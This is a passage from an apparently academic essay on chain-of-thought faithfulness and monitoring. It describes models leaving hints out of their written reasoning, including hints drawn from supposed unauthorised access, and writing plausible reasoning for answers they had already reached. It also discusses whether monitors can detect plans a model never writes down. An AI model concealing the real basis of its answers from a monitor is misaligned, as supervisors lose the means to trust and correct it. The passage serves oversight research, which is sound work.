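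One objection is that much reasoning seems to serve no purpose. When Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short on easy science questions, it nearly always gave the same answer. A defender could reply that checking an answer, like proofreading, is useful even if it rarely changes the result.

If models left hints out of their reasoning to save space, reasoning that omits the hints should be shorter, but Anthropic found that it was longer on average. This counts against brevity as the reason, though even long reasoning can leave out a sentence that would not help to solve the problem.

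The account is also least reassuring in cases where disclosure matters most. When a prompt offered an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was faithful about it 41 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 19 percent. A supervisor would want to know about the source, even though mentioning it may not help the model answer correctly.

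### What can a supervisor conclude?

The total indirect effect can help a supervisor decide whether to have the model reason without seeing the hint. But it is an average for one kind of hint on one set of questions, so it does not show why the model gave a particular answer, or whether another input, such as an applicant's race, would act through the reasoning text in the same way.

A large total indirect effect also makes the argument worth checking, because errors in it can change the answer. A reader who knows about circuits could reject the claim that an electrical path must be "open" because it has to be unobstructed. They would not need to know that a hint had led the model to make that claim. Finding a bad argument is therefore easier than finding out what caused it.

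If the direct effect is close to zero for every run, the hint can affect the answer only by changing the written reasoning, but a reader still has to be able to understand that reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores this separately as legibility, and uses "coverage" for whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. High scores on both would show that a reader can follow the argument, but a model could write an equally clear and complete argument for an answer it had already reached.

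Looking at internal states doesn't remove the need for causal tests either. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They removed these shared features and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8 percent more likely than usual to show an above-average effect, and some features that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

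Supervision can still work without a complete explanation. Barez and colleagues accept that a monitor can benefit from text that contains some evidence of malicious intent, even if it leaves out much else. A supervisor can investigate an incriminating sentence whether or not it caused the answer. The absence of such a sentence is weaker evidence, and its value depends on whether the model could have carried out its plan without writing it down. Legible text with no sign of a plan is more reassuring when the model can't do the task without written reasoning than when it could do the task in a single step.
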